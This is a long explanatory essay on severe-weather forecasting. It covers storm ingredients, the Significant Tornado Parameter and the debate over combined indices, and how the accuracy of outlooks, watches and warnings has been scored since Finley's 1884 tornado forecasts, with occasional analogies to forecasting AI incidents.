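An ordinary thunderstorm needs only three of the four ingredients of tornadic storms: moisture, instability and lift. Rising air expands and cools. Once its water vapour starts to condense, it releases heat, so the air cools more slowly as it rises further. If the surrounding air gets colder with height faster than the rising air does, the rising air eventually becomes warmer than its surroundings and keeps rising by itself, like a hot-air balloon. Instability is this steep drop in the surrounding temperature with height. Moisture supplies the heat, and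 lift pushes the air up to the level where it begins to rise freely.

Forecasters measure the energy available to the rising air as convective available potential energy (CAPE), in joules per kilogram. If all of it turned into motion, the top speed of the updraft would follow from the formula for kinetic energy:

w = √(2 × CAPE)

On the evening before the Iowa flood, convective available potential energy (CAPE) was 4,300 J/kg, which gives a theoretical maximum updraft speed of about 93 metres per second. Real updrafts are much slower because rain weighs them down and dry air mixes in.

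CAPE is only potential energy. Over the American plains a layer of warm, dry air from the Rockies and the Mexican highlands often lies on top of humid air from the Gulf. Forecasters call this layer a cap, and the energy needed to push air through it convective inhibition. When the cap is strong, the sky can stay clear even if CAPE is very high.

The lift that breaks the cap usually comes from a small feature, such as a front or a dryline (the boundary between humid Gulf air and dry air from the west). According to *Severe Weather Ingredients*, a set of lecture slides by Galarneau, Lyons and colleagues (2026), a large weather system raises air at 1 to 10 centimetres per second, so the air needs about six hours to reach the level of free ascent. Along a front or dryline, air rises at about a metre per second and gets there in under an hour. The large system mostly helps by weakening the cap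 and making temperature fall faster with height, and the front or dryline then starts the storm.

Quiet weather can be part of the build-up to a severe storm. Thunderstorms use up moisture about ten times as fast as large weather systems can supply it, so a region with storms every afternoon has little left for a big one. A cap that prevents storms lets moisture and heat accumulate beneath it. Doswell and colleagues warn that days of calm make forecasters less vigilant just as conditions are getting worse.

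### What wind shear adds

An ordinary thunderstorm tends to destroy itself. Rain falls back through or near the updraft, evaporation chills the air, and the cold air spreads along the ground and cuts off the supply of warm air. Wind shear helps prevent this. When the wind changes strongly with height, it carries the rain several kilometres away from the updraft, and the storm can last much longer.

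Shear also makes storms rotate. If the wind is faster higher up, the air rolls like a log on the ground. An updraft tilts the roll upright and stretches it, which makes it spin faster. A storm with a lasting, rotating updraft is called a supercell. Thompson's *Explanation of SPC Severe Weather Parameters*, a Storm Prediction Center guide, associates supercells with a wind difference of at least 35 to 40 knots (18 to 21 metres per second) between the ground and 6 km up.

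Most supercells never produce a tornado. A tornado forms only if the rotation reaches the ground, so forecasters look for two further conditions in the lowest kilometre or so of air. One is strong wind shear, which they measure as storm-relative helicity, the amount of spin an updraft can take in from the surrounding wind. The other is a low cloud base, a sign of humid air near the ground. Less rain evaporates in humid air, so the downdrafts are warmer and lighter, and the storm can more easily lift and stretch the air they bring down.

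Each kind of event needs its own list of ingredients. The strong winds that help supercells form also move them along quickly, which limits the rain at any one place, so conditions that are excellent for tornadoes may be poor for flash floods.

### Necessary but not sufficient

A thunderstorm requires moisture, instability and lift, and a supercell also requires strong wind shear. If forecasters are confident that one of these ingredients will be missing, they can rule out that type of storm. Weak shear doesn't entirely rule out tornadoes, because a few form without a supercell. Even when all the ingredients are present in a region, any given town will usually have no tornado.

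One reason is that the ingredients have to be in the same place at the same time. On the morning of the Nevada flood, the steepest temperature drop and the deepest moisture were in adjacent areas, which Doswell and colleagues describe as typical. When the two do overlap, something usually provides the lift, and the resulting storms quickly use up the instability, so the overlap is brief. A forecaster has to predict where and when the overlap will occur.

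Storms also affect each other. Cold air flowing out of one storm can start a new one or undercut one nearby. How the first storms behave partly determines whether the afternoon brings a few isolated supercells or a solid line of storms, which greatly affects the tornado risk.

The list of ingredients for tornadoes is also incomplete. In *SCP & STP*, slides from a forecasting course, Thompson, Moore and Lyons state that there is currently no reliable way to measure or estimate how rotation forms close to the ground. Two supercells in air that looks the same can therefore differ in this crucial process without forecasters knowing beforehand.

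Because of this gap, when a storm surprises everyone, a forecaster can always say that some small, unobserved process supplied the missing ingredient. Doswell and colleagues accept that this is sometimes true, but call the argument "basically unscientific" because it assumes an explanation without any evidence. If forecasters could also add an ingredient after every miss and blame an unseen flaw for every false alarm, no outcome could refute the method, and the list of ingredients would not help them predict storms.

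### From ingredients to an index

An ingredient is a condition in the air, while an index is a number calculated from measurements to summarise one or more ingredients. An index can miss conditions that matter for the forecast, as in the Iowa flood. Doswell and colleagues compare balloon measurements from Omaha on the evening before the flood with those from 24 hours earlier, when a strong cap had prevented storms.

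| Measurement | A day earlier | Evening before the flood |
|---|---|---|
| Lifted index | −7.1 | −7.3 |
| Total totals index | 52.7 | 52.1 |
| CAPE (J/kg) | 3,050 | 4,300 |
| Convective inhibition (J/kg) | 140 | 8 |
| Water vapour in the column (mm) | 37 | 48 |

The first two rows are traditional stability indices, which use temperature and humidity at only a few fixed heights. They barely changed, and in opposite directions. (A more negative lifted index and a higher total totals index both mean less stable air.) By the second night, however, the cap had almost disappeared and the air held nearly a third more water. A forecaster who checked only the two indices would have seen no reason to treat that night differently.

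The best-known index for tornadoes tries to avoid this by including more ingredients. The Significant Tornado Parameter (STP) estimates how well the conditions overlap for tornadoes rated F2 or stronger on a scale from 0 to 5. In Thompson's guide, the formula is:

STP = (CAPE / 1500) × ((2000 − cloud base) / 1000) × (helicity / 150) × (shear / 20) × ((inhibition + 200) / 150)

Inhibition is a negative number here, so a stronger cap lowers the last factor. Several rules limit the factors:

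- The cloud-base factor is 1 if the base is below 1,000 metres, and 0 if it is above 2,000 metres.
- The shear factor is 0 below 12.5 metres per second and stays at 1.5 above 30.
- The inhibition factor is 1 if inhibition is weaker than −50 J/kg.
- The whole index is 0 if the air feeding the storm comes from above a stable layer at the ground.

Here is the calculation for an invented but realistic spring afternoon:

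| Quantity | Value | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| CAPE | 2,500 J/kg | 1.67 |
| Height of cloud base | 1,200 m | 0.80 |
| Helicity | 250 m²/s² | 1.67 |
| Shear through the lower half of the storm | 25 m/s | 1.25 |
| Inhibition | −80 J/kg | 0.80 |

The product is 2.2. According to the guide, a majority of significant tornadoes have occurred with values above 1, while most supercells without tornadoes have had values below 1.

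Thompson and his co-authors give two reasons for multiplying. The index falls to zero if a necessary ingredient is absent, and a strong ingredient can compensate for a weak one. They also list the second property as a weakness. With a cloud base at 1,000 metres, shear of 20 metres per second and a weak cap, a CAPE of 500 and a helicity of 500 give an STP of 1.1. So do a CAPE of 5,000 and a helicity of 50. The first is a windy day with little energy and the second a very energetic day with little spin near the ground, and nobody would expect the same weather from both. (Their slides list an inhibition of −150 J/kg for these examples, which would give 0.37. The value of 1.1 requires −50 or weaker.)

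The index also assumes that a supercell already exists. It doesn't measure whether a storm will form, so the STP can be 5 on an afternoon when the cap holds and no storm develops.

### The case against combined indices

Doswell and Schultz (2006), in *On the Use of Indices and Parameters in Forecasting Severe Storms*, argue that most such numbers have not been shown to be forecast parameters. A diagnostic variable describes the current state of the air. It is a forecast parameter only if its present value predicts later weather, which few researchers had tested. CAPE, for example, exists only where moisture and a steep temperature drop with height already overlap. If the two are 300 km apart in the morning and on course to meet by evening, morning CAPE may be near zero and give the forecaster no indication of the danger.

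Doswell and Schultz's main example is the energy-helicity index, which multiplies CAPE by helicity and divides by 160,000. No physical law contains that product. They imagine a world where these two quantities determine perfectly whether a supercell produces a tornado. On a graph with CAPE on one axis and helicity on the other, tornadoes would fill some region, probably an irregular one. A forecaster could use the graph to predict every case correctly, but would make mistakes using only the product, because many points inside the region would have the same product as points outside it.

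The same objection applies to the STP but not to the flash-flood formula. The flash-flood formula multiplies efficiency, ascent and moisture because their product is a rainfall rate in millimetres per hour. The STP's designers, by contrast, multiplied its factors for convenience. An STP of 2 therefore need not mean twice the chance of a tornado that an STP of 1 does, and forecasters can only learn the chance at either value by comparing past STP values with what happened.

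The designers also chose the constants to reflect values they considered typical, and typical values differ between regions. Doswell and Schultz cite a study of California tornadoes in which CAPE was of little use for separating days with tornadoes from days without, whereas shear in the lowest kilometre appeared to work. The Storm Prediction Center has itself published more than one set of constants. Another of its pages, *Significant Tornado Parameter (STP)*, divides the shear by 12 instead of 20, which raises the example above from 2.2 to 2.7. The original 2003 version, which had no inhibition factor and measured shear and helicity over fixed depths, would give 4.2 for the same numbers.

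Fixed thresholds cause a further problem. If the shear in the example were 12.5 metres per second, the STP would be 1.1, but at 12.4 it would be zero. No real storm responds so abruptly, and the estimate of shear is not that precise. Doswell and colleagues had already called thresholds "intellectual traps for the unwary" in the flash-flood paper, where they give 25 mm an hour as only the crudest guide to when rain counts as heavy.

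Doswell and Schultz set out a test for any index that someone proposes as a forecast tool:

- Choose the threshold on one set of cases and check it on a separate set.
- Include days when nothing happened, as well as days with tornadoes.
- Compare the result with a simple method such as climatology.
- Repeat the test for values measured 12, 6, 3 and 1 hours before the event.

The studies behind the energy-helicity index compared supercells that produced strong tornadoes with supercells that did not. This was a good start, but each group had only about 30 relevant cases, and some of the storms happened up to three hours before the nominal time of the measurement. Such studies can show that the air near tornadoes differs from the air near other supercells, but not that a forecaster could have used the difference in advance.

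Richard Thompson, who led the development of the STP, reviewed the paper, and the journal printed the reviews with it. He found the paper "mildly degrading to professional forecasters". He wrote that in 13 years at the National Weather Service he had never seen a professional turn the current value of an index straight into a forecast. Forecasters look at the ingredients separately, consider how each will change, and use the index to see where they overlap. Doswell and Schultz replied that they had seen misuse themselves, though they had no formal evidence of it, and that long experience with an index is no substitute for checking its record.

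Thompson is probably right about how good forecasters work, and Doswell and Schultz are right about the burden of proof. They disagree less in practice than their tone suggests. Doswell and Schultz would keep even an arbitrary index if it passed a rigorous test and nothing better existed. Thompson wrote the guide to the Storm Prediction Center's page of hourly analyses, and that page includes a warning that most of its parameters "have not been tested as prognostic tools". Forecasters can reasonably use an index to find the part of the map that deserves attention, as long as they then look at the ingredients behind it.

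### From outlook to warning on 25 April 2026

At 1 a.m. local time on Saturday, 25 April 2026, the Storm Prediction Center issued an outlook for the 24 hours from 7 a.m. The Watchers (2026) reports that it put parts of central and southeast Oklahoma at moderate risk, the second-highest of five levels. None of the storms it described had formed yet, but the forecaster expected a dryline and a wandering front to meet very unstable air beneath a strong jet stream. These conditions supply ingredients for severe storms: instability, lift along the boundaries, and shear from the fast winds aloft.

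Forecasters can issue outlooks much earlier, but with less detail. Five days before a violent tornado near Enderlin, North Dakota, in June 2025, the center's forecasters discussed in their outlook where a ridge of high pressure would be, according to Wikipedia's *2025 Enderlin tornado*. At that range, forecasters can predict only the large-scale pattern that might bring the ingredients together.

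The Storm Prediction Center's *Mesoscale Discussion 0532* (2026), a short technical bulletin issued at 5:25 p.m. on 25 April, reported two supercells in Le Flore County, on Oklahoma's eastern border, moving toward Arkansas. An earlier watch already covered the area to the west. The bulletin gave an 80% chance that the center would issue a new watch, which is different from the chance of a tornado.

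The center's watch, reprinted in *Tornado Watch in effect* (2026), came 20 minutes later. It covered southwest Arkansas until 1 a.m. and mentioned a few possible tornadoes, gusts of up to 70 mph and hail up to 3 inches across. With supercells already nearby, there was little doubt that storms would form, but the forecasters still needed the ingredients to judge how those supercells and any new storms would develop in the air ahead of them.

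This watch depended on observed storms as well as conditions, unlike a watch issued before any storm exists. It covered a smaller area and a shorter period than the outlook and gave more detail about the hazards, but it still could not show which town was in danger.

Warnings follow individual storms. The most serious one that day was for a storm in Clay County, Texas, far west of the Arkansas watch. Ryan Hall, Y'all's *April 25, 2026 Severe Weather Recap* (2026), a weather broadcaster's blog post, says that the warning came right after television crews confirmed a large tornado near the town of Windthorst. By then, people could see the danger without knowing the CAPE.

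Forecasters usually don't have to wait for a sighting before they issue a tornado warning. On the night of the Enderlin tornado, forecasters in Grand Forks issued a warning at 11:25 p.m. for parts of three counties, valid for 35 minutes. The National Weather Service's *Tornado Warning* (2025) gives the storm's position, speed and direction, and lists "Radar indicated rotation" as its evidence. At 11:49 p.m. they issued another warning, for a storm southwest of Fargo. This second National Weather Service *Tornado Warning* (2025) lists "Radar confirmed tornado" as its evidence and includes an instruction to take cover immediately.

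Forecasters therefore make the main shift from conditions to observation between the watch and the warning, when they turn from what the air over a region could produce to what one storm is doing. Information about conditions is still useful then, because radar can detect rotation but may not show how strong a tornado is. Thompson and colleagues cite recent studies in which combining the STP with a tornado's radar signature gave a reliable estimate of its strength while it was still on the ground.

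## How accurate storm outlooks, watches and warnings have been

A forecast based on sound physics can still be wrong too often to use, and the only way to find out is to check its record. People have argued about how to score such records since 1884, when a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps published the results of an experiment in forecasting tornadoes.

### Finley's tornado forecasts

Sergeant John Finley worked with 18 districts in the central and eastern United States. Twice a day from March to May 1884, he stated whether conditions in each district were favourable or unfavourable for tornadoes, usually for the next eight hours. In today's terms he was issuing watches. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, arranges the results in a two-by-two table:

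| Finley's forecast | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 28 hits | 72 false alarms | 100 |
| Unfavourable | 23 misses | 2,680 correct negatives | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley reported the share of forecasts that were correct, which is (28 + 2,680) / 2,803, or 96.6%. Two months later, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that someone who forecast "no tornado" every time would have been right in 2,752 cases, or 98.2%. Finley scored lower because his 72 false alarms outnumbered his 28 hits.

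Two other measures leave out the 2,680 easy cases:

hit rate = hits / (hits + misses) = 28 / 51 = 55%

false alarm ratio = false alarms / (hits + false alarms) = 72 / 100 = 72%

The hit rate, which meteorologists call the probability of detection, is the share of events that the forecaster predicted. The false alarm ratio is the share of predictions that were not followed by an event. Neither is much use alone. Someone who never forecasts a tornado raises no false alarms but has a hit rate of zero, while someone who calls every district favourable every day has a hit rate of 100% but a false alarm ratio of 98.2%.

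The table also contains the conditional probabilities from the first section. Tornadoes occurred in 1.8% of all cases, in 28% of those Finley called favourable and in 0.85% of those he called unfavourable. Using only surface weather maps, he picked out cases in which the chance of a tornado was about 15 times the base rate. His forecasts therefore contained a lot of information, even though most of his alarms were false.

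How much credit does he deserve for that? Gilbert wanted to remove the hits that come from luck. If Finley had scattered his 100 tornado forecasts at random, he would have expected 1.8 hits. Gilbert subtracted these from the hits, and also from the number of cases in which a tornado was forecast or observed:

(28 − 1.8) / (28 + 72 + 23 − 1.8) = 0.216

The philosopher C. S. Peirce proposed a different score a few months after Finley's paper. He took the hit rate and subtracted the share of quiet cases in which Finley had raised a false alarm:

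28 / 51 − 72 / 2,752 = 0.523

Both scores are 1 for a perfect forecaster and 0 for a guesser, yet Peirce's is more than twice as high because it divides the 72 false alarms by the very large number of quiet cases, so they barely lower the score. When an event is rare, a forecaster can raise many false alarms and still do well on this kind of score. Anyone who quotes a single high score for forecasts of rare events should also show the whole table.

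CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a teaching page by Australian weather researchers, calculates an odds ratio of 45. This means that the odds of a tornado were 45 times higher when Finley forecast one than when he did not. The page wrongly interprets the ratio as odds of 45 to 1 that a tornado forecast would be a hit. With 28 hits and 72 false alarms, those odds were about 5 to 2 against.

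### Scoring a probability

Finley answered yes or no. Modern outlooks give probabilities, which need different measures.

Calibration, which meteorologists call reliability, is how closely the stated probabilities match how often events happen. If a forecaster gives a 10% chance on a thousand occasions, the event should happen on about a hundred of them. Calibration alone is not enough, because a forecaster who gives the base rate every day will be well calibrated but will never identify which days are dangerous.

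The Brier score measures the size of the errors:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 10% forecast scores 0.01 if the event doesn't happen and 0.81 if it does.

Skill is the improvement over a simple reference forecast, usually the base rate:

skill = 1 − (Brier score of the forecasts / Brier score of the reference)

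Perfect forecasts have a skill of 1. Forecasts only as accurate as the base rate have a skill of 0, and less accurate ones have negative skill.

Suppose Finley had given a probability of 28% whenever he thought conditions were favourable and 0.85% otherwise. His Brier score would have been 0.0153. Always giving the base rate of 1.8% would have scored 0.0179, so his skill would have been 0.14. (This flatters him, because nobody knew those percentages until the season was over. The mathematician M. H. Doolittle got the same 0.14 in 1885 by another route.)

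Skill scores for rare events are usually low, even for very good forecasts. In the invented hospitals from the first section, the chance of a serious incident is 2% if all four enabling conditions are present and 0.02% if one is missing. A forecaster who knew both numbers exactly, and knew which hospitals had all four conditions, would have a skill score of only 0.016. The score is low because even the dangerous hospitals have no serious incident 98% of the time.

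### Outlooks

Herman, Nielsen and Schumacher (2018), in *Probabilistic Verification of Storm Prediction Center Convective Outlooks*, scored 2,922 outlooks issued on the morning of the day they covered, from 2009 to 2016. They also scored about 1,570 outlooks issued one day ahead and as many issued two days ahead, from September 2012 to the end of 2016. The event being forecast was at least one report of severe weather within 40 km of a point during a 24-hour period. They compared the outlooks with the base rate for that place and time of year, calculated from 30 years of reports. This base rate is harder to beat than a national average because it already reflects known patterns, such as tornadoes in Oklahoma in May.

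| Forecast | Skill, reading the map in steps | Skill, reading it smoothly |
|---|---|---|
| Tornadoes, same day | 0.049 | 0.059 |
| Large hail, same day | 0.076 | 0.096 |
| Damaging wind, same day | 0.093 | 0.130 |
| Any of the three, one day ahead | 0.055 | 0.066 |
| Any of the three, two days ahead | 0.028 | 0.040 |

An outlook map shows only a few probability lines, such as 5% and 10%, so the two columns use different assumptions about the points between them. Reading in steps treats every point between the 5% and 10% lines as 5%, while reading smoothly assumes that the chance rises gradually from one line to the next. The outlooks were more accurate than the base rate in every row under both readings.

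How well calibrated the outlooks were also depends on whether their probabilities are read in steps or smoothly. Read in steps, the tornado probabilities were too low. Where they were 5%, a tornado followed more than 10% of the time. Read smoothly, they were much closer to the observed frequencies, but the hail and wind probabilities, which were reasonably calibrated in steps, were too high. The highest wind probabilities were too high even in steps. Forecasters gave a 60% chance of damaging wind at only about one point in 100,000, and damaging wind was reported at those points less than 60% of the time.

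Herman and colleagues also sorted the results by two storm ingredients, CAPE (the energy available to rising air) and wind shear through the lowest 6 km. The forecasts had skill over most combinations. They did worse than forecasting the base rate where shear was very weak, and for tornadoes also where shear was strong but there was little CAPE. Storms like these, with one strong ingredient and one weak one, are rare but do occur. The pattern was similar across seasons. Tornado outlooks were best in spring and in November, when strong fronts and large weather systems organise the storms, and had very little skill in August.

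For the most violent weather, the center marks areas where it sees at least a 10% chance of a "significant" event, meaning a tornado rated EF2 or higher (EF is the current 0-to-5 damage scale), gusts of at least 75 mph, or hail at least 2 inches across. Herman and colleagues found a skill of 0.028 for significant tornadoes, 0.008 for hail and about zero for wind. These scores are low partly because forecasters could choose only between 0 and 10% at any point, while the base rate could take small values such as 0.3%, which are usually closer to the truth.

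Hitchens and Brooks (2017), in *Determining Criteria for Missed Events to Evaluate Significant Severe Convective Outlooks*, divided the country into 80 km squares and examined the years 2005 to 2015. Forecasters issued an outlook for significant wind on about 10 days a year, but judging by storm reports, about 51 days a year deserved one. The hit rate for wind was around 50% on days with an outlook. It fell to between 9% and 17%, depending on the hour of issue, when the researchers included the days forecasters had missed. For significant tornadoes, including missed days lowered the hit rate much less, from 74–79% to 49–65%.

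Scoring only the days with a forecast therefore overrates the forecaster, sometimes by a factor of three or more. The figures depend on what counts as a missed day. Hitchens and Brooks counted a day as missed only if it had at least three reports close together, and they admit their criteria are somewhat arbitrary.

The false alarm ratio of a probability forecast is hard to interpret without knowing the probability. For all significant weather combined, about 87% of the squares inside these outlook areas had no event. The forecasters had given only a chance of 10% or more, so readers should expect roughly nine in ten squares to be empty.

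Outlooks have also improved over the decades. Hitchens and Brooks summarise their earlier finding that from the mid-1990s forecasters drew smaller outlook areas and placed them better. The false alarm ratio fell with little change in the hit rate. This is real progress, because a forecaster who only becomes more cautious will lose hits along with the false alarms.

### Watches

Watches are the closest parallel to forecasting AI incidents from enabling conditions. The Storm Prediction Center aims to issue them at least two hours before the first tornado, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Tornadoes* (2025).

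According to Storm Prediction Center figures, at least one tornado occurred in 56.1% of tornado watches from 1980 to 1999. That makes the false alarm ratio 43.9%, compared with Finley's 72%. The comparison is rough because Finley's districts were probably several times the size of a modern watch, which made hits easier, but he had only about 800 stations to report tornadoes.

These figures are based on the watches issued and leave out tornadoes that struck where no watch was in force, so they cannot be used to calculate a hit rate.

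Watches now also give the probabilities that hazards of a certain intensity will occur inside their boundaries. Harrison and Rogers (2018), in *Predicting 12-hour Storm Reports Using Random Forest Classification*, write that verification has shown the center's probability forecasts to be reliable overall, but this is a general remark about the center's forecasts and doesn't show how accurate watches are.

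Indirect evidence also suggests that watches identify the right places. *Evaluation of NWS Watch and Warning Performance* shows that from 1997 to 2007, local offices' tornado warnings had a much higher hit rate and slightly fewer false alarms when a tornado watch was already in force. The offices did worst when there was no watch.

The watch may have made local forecasters more alert, or tornadoes inside watches may be easier to warn for because they form in air with stronger ingredients. Brotzge (2013) found that tornadoes in air with more CAPE, more shear and a higher Significant Tornado Parameter (STP) had higher hit rates and longer warning times. Separating the two explanations would require comparing warnings in similar air with and without a watch.

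### Warnings

Forecasters usually base a warning on a storm already visible on radar, and a warning is more precise than a watch about place and time. But its advantage in accuracy is in some respects smaller than this might suggest.

Brooks and Correia (2018), in *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings*, examined every tornado warning from 1986 to 2016. They grouped tornadoes by whether a warning came before the tornado formed, came while it was on the ground, or never came.

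| Year | Warning before | Warning during | No warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 26% | 8% | 66% |
| 2000 | 56% | 9% | 35% |
| 2011 | 70% | 9% | 21% |
| 2014 | 47% | 12% | 41% |
| 2016 | 50% | 14% | 36% |

The rise up to 2011 was a success, and Brooks and Correia attribute the gains of the early 1990s mostly to a new radar network. However, among tornadoes with advance warning, the average notice was 18.8 minutes from 1986 to 2011, with no significant trend.

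The official statistics concealed this. Until 2007 the National Weather Service counted a tornado without advance warning as having zero minutes of notice and included it in the average:

official lead time = share with advance warning × average notice for that share

Even with notice constant at 18.8 minutes, the official figure would have risen from about 5 minutes in 1986 to 13 in 2011, because more families were getting that notice. A reader could easily mistake the rise for an extra eight minutes for each family to reach the basement.

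The hit rate then fell in 2012 and kept falling for two more years. Brooks and Correia argue that the forecasts did not get worse. They use signal detection theory to separate two factors that affect the hit rate: how well the available evidence distinguishes storms that will produce a tornado from those that won't, and how much evidence a forecaster requires before issuing a warning. Raising that threshold reduces false alarms and increases misses, even if the forecaster judges storms as well as before.

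After a tornado devastated Joplin, Missouri, in May 2011, official inquiries called for fewer false alarms. The next year forecasters issued fewer warnings and cut their default length from 45 minutes to 30. False alarms and hits both fell, in about the proportion expected from the theory. At the false alarm ratio of the time, around 75%, lowering the ratio by one percentage point should lower the hit rate by about two.

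I don't think the tornadoes themselves explain the change better, since their strength and duration hardly differed between the two periods. Nobody had demanded fewer false alarms in severe thunderstorm warnings, and those warnings changed little or not at all in 2012. The main weakness of the analysis is that the theory requires the number of storms that forecasters considered but did not warn for, which nobody records. Brooks and Correia therefore assumed that one in ten of the storms under consideration produces a tornado. They report that other values would change the size of the results but not their direction.

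*Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's National Weather Service* (Bewley, Brinson and colleagues, 2025), written for the Commerce Department's inspector general, is the newest official evaluation. The service's goals are a hit rate of at least 72%, an average lead time of at least 13 minutes and a false alarm ratio of at most 71%. In the 12 fiscal years to 2022, it met the false alarm goal nine times, but it has consistently missed the other two since fiscal 2011.

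Even these figures overstate how much notice the service gives before a tornado touches down. Since late 2007 it has split each tornado into one-minute segments and averaged the notice over all of them. In December 2022 a tornado near Dallas was on the ground for 16 minutes, and the warning came 7 minutes after it touched down, yet the official lead time was 2.65 minutes. Bewley and colleagues calculate that this method adds 0.85 minutes to the average lead time. The public website still describes the older definition.

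The most dangerous tornadoes get better warnings. According to Brooks and Correia, about 90% of tornadoes rated 3 after 2000 had an advance warning, compared with 60–70% of the weakest. Warnings for tornadoes rated EF3 or higher have also met the official lead-time goal since 2008. Only about 44 of the roughly 1,400 tornadoes each year are that strong, so they barely affect the national average.

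Forecasters may eventually be able to warn before radar shows anything. An experimental system called Warn-on-Forecast runs detailed simulations of individual storms. *2025 In a Flash* (2025), the National Severe Storms Laboratory's annual report, describes how forecasters using it alerted first responders in Carter County, Missouri, more than two hours before an EF3 tornado in March 2025. That is unusually long notice, but it is a single hit, compared with Finley's 28, and the accuracy of such alerts can't be judged without also counting false alarms and misses.

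### When the index is high and nothing happens

Brotzge's result covers only tornadoes that occurred and the air around them, so it cannot give the chance of a tornado when the STP is high. That calculation also needs the afternoons when the index was high and no tornado formed. Someone has counted the equivalent cases for flash floods.

Flash flood guidance is an estimate of how much rain would fill small streams to the top of their banks. It depends mainly on how wet the soil is and on the shape of the land. Forecasters compare it with the rainfall measured by radar and gauges, and consider a warning when the rainfall exceeds it. The ratio of rainfall to guidance is an index in the sense used in the previous section.

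*CONUS-Wide Evaluation of National Weather Service Flash Flood Guidance Products* (Clark, Gourley and colleagues, 2014) checked flash flood guidance against 14,827 flash flood reports from October 2006 to August 2010. It counted a forecast whenever rain exceeded the guidance in an area. There were 5,751 hits, 9,076 misses and 88,560 false alarms. The forecasts therefore matched 39% of the reports, and 94% of the forecasts were false alarms.

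Clark and colleagues tried threshold ratios from 0.5 to 3 and compared them using the critical success index, which divides hits by the sum of hits, misses and false alarms, so a perfect score is 1. The best score against flood reports was 0.07, at a ratio of 1.5. Higher thresholds removed false alarms but missed too many floods.

This test evaluates only the index. Forecasters, who also consider the storm, the terrain and what has happened there before, did not issue 94,000 warnings based on it. The physics behind the guidance is sensible, and every flood it predicts has one of the right ingredients, but an index built on true causes can still be a poor alarm when used alone.

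Part of the failure may come from the reports, which can miss floods that happen when nobody is awake to see them. Stream gauges record those floods too, and when the researchers used 244 gauges instead of the reports, the best score rose from 0.07 to 0.20. However, the gauges covered only 2,244 floods and missed most flooded streets and any stream without a gauge, so the researchers still trusted the reports more.

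### Gaps in the storm record

All of these scores assume that an event happened if there was a storm report and didn't happen if there wasn't, which is often wrong. In the flash flood study, the three western regions had between 0.3 and 2 reports per 1,000 square kilometres, while the other nine had between 4 and 14. Climate explains some of the difference, but much of the West has few people, and floods in empty canyons go unreported.

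A correct tornado forecast is counted as a false alarm if nobody reports the tornado. If unreported tornadoes had occurred in 20 of Finley's 72 recorded false alarms, his true false alarm ratio would have been 52% instead of 72%. Finley himself complained that he had too few stations to cover the districts.

The way storms are recorded also changes over time. The Congressional Research Service notes that it is uncertain whether tornadoes in the United States have become more frequent, because better detection, more media coverage, a larger population and phones with cameras would all raise the count. In January 2010 the National Weather Service raised the minimum size of severe hail from 0.75 inches to 1 inch, which considerably reduced the number of reports. Tornado strength is estimated from damage, so a violent tornado that crosses open fields can get a low rating.

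The AI incident databases have the same problems. But unlike people forecasting AI incidents, meteorologists have a good record of the conditions, even where the record of storms is poor. Weather services measure temperature, humidity and wind everywhere, including places where nobody reports hail.

Brooks, Lee and Craven used atmospheric conditions in 2003 to estimate how often severe storms threaten different parts of the world. They worked out which combinations of instability and wind shear occur with severe storms in the United States, where reports are relatively good. They then counted how often each region had the same combinations in a global reconstruction of past weather. This produced a climatology, or long-term base rate, that doesn't depend on whether anyone was there to see the storms.

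Counting how often storm-favouring conditions occur gives a base rate for storms only if the same conditions produce storms equally often everywhere, and there are reasons to doubt this. A strong cap can prevent storms in one region on days that would be violent in another. As the previous section mentioned, CAPE is of little use for identifying tornado days in California. The method is probably most valuable as a check on the reports. If two neighbouring countries have the same conditions and one reports ten times as many tornadoes, the other may well be failing to record some.

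### Forecasts without hand-picked ingredients

Until recently, people had to choose which features of the air to look at. *Identifying severe weather hazards further in the future with AI* (Snider, 2026) describes an experimental system that makes much of that choice unnecessary. The US National Science Foundation's National Center for Atmospheric Research (NSF NCAR) runs the system every day and publishes its forecasts online.

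The system first uses AI weather models to predict the large-scale weather for the coming week, which takes minutes instead of the hours a traditional model needs. A second algorithm then turns each prediction into a chance of severe weather. According to NSF NCAR's *Real-time Emulator-Based Medium-Range Convective Hazard Forecasts*, the system combines 100 simulations, and severe weather means at least one report of a tornado, hail or damaging wind within 40 km.

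Traditional models' forecasts for six to eight days ahead are often only slightly better than the base rate. NSF NCAR reports that its new approach showed improved skill up to a week ahead in preliminary tests. These forecasts cover severe weather as a whole and don't describe individual storms. An earlier system from the same laboratory gives separate chances for tornadoes, hail and wind, but only for the next 48 hours.

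Zhanxiang Hua, who led the study behind the new system, says that it can predict severe weather without some of the ingredients that forecasters usually look for. Storms still need moisture and instability, but the algorithm works from basic weather variables, so nobody has to calculate certain ingredients for it first. CAPE is calculated from temperature and humidity at different heights, and shear is calculated from the wind. An algorithm with enough of the underlying data could learn something equivalent to both, or something better.

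Forecasters don't need to choose the ingredients by hand if they have enough data. A neural network can use the separate quantities directly, which supports Doswell and Schultz's complaint about combined indices.

The algorithm needs a great many examples, while a list of ingredients based on physics can be useful with very few past cases. The laboratory could draw on decades of daily weather and thousands of storm reports a year. The algorithm also learns to predict reports, so it will presumably underestimate the danger wherever people fail to report storms.

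Human forecasters still make operational forecasts. Harrison, Jirak and Marsh (2026) write in *Lessons Learned from the Development and Implementation of AI Forecast Guidance* that the Storm Prediction Center already uses machine-learned models for tornadoes, wind, hail and wildfires to help its forecasters. They add that several difficulties may have slowed the adoption of these tools.

### A region or a particular storm

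Storm outlooks have shown that conditions can give a useful probability for a region over hours or days. They beat a demanding base rate across thousands of forecasts over eight years. Their skill is modest, shrinks quickly with each extra day of lead time, and disappears for some kinds of storm.

There is no comparable evidence that forecasters can tell from conditions which storm will produce a tornado. They identify the storm mostly with radar, once it exists, and in 2016 they did so in advance for only half of all tornadoes.

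A tornado is far more likely to strike near a given building than to hit it. Suppose the morning outlook gives a 10% chance of a tornado within 25 miles of the Oklahoma principal's school. A circle of that radius covers about 1,960 square miles. If a tornado damages half a square mile somewhere inside it, the chance that it hits the school is about 0.1 × 0.5 / 1,960, or 1 in 39,000. The principal has good reason to cancel the evening game and check the shelter, even though the school will almost certainly not be hit.

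## The conditions for a serious AI incident and how to measure them

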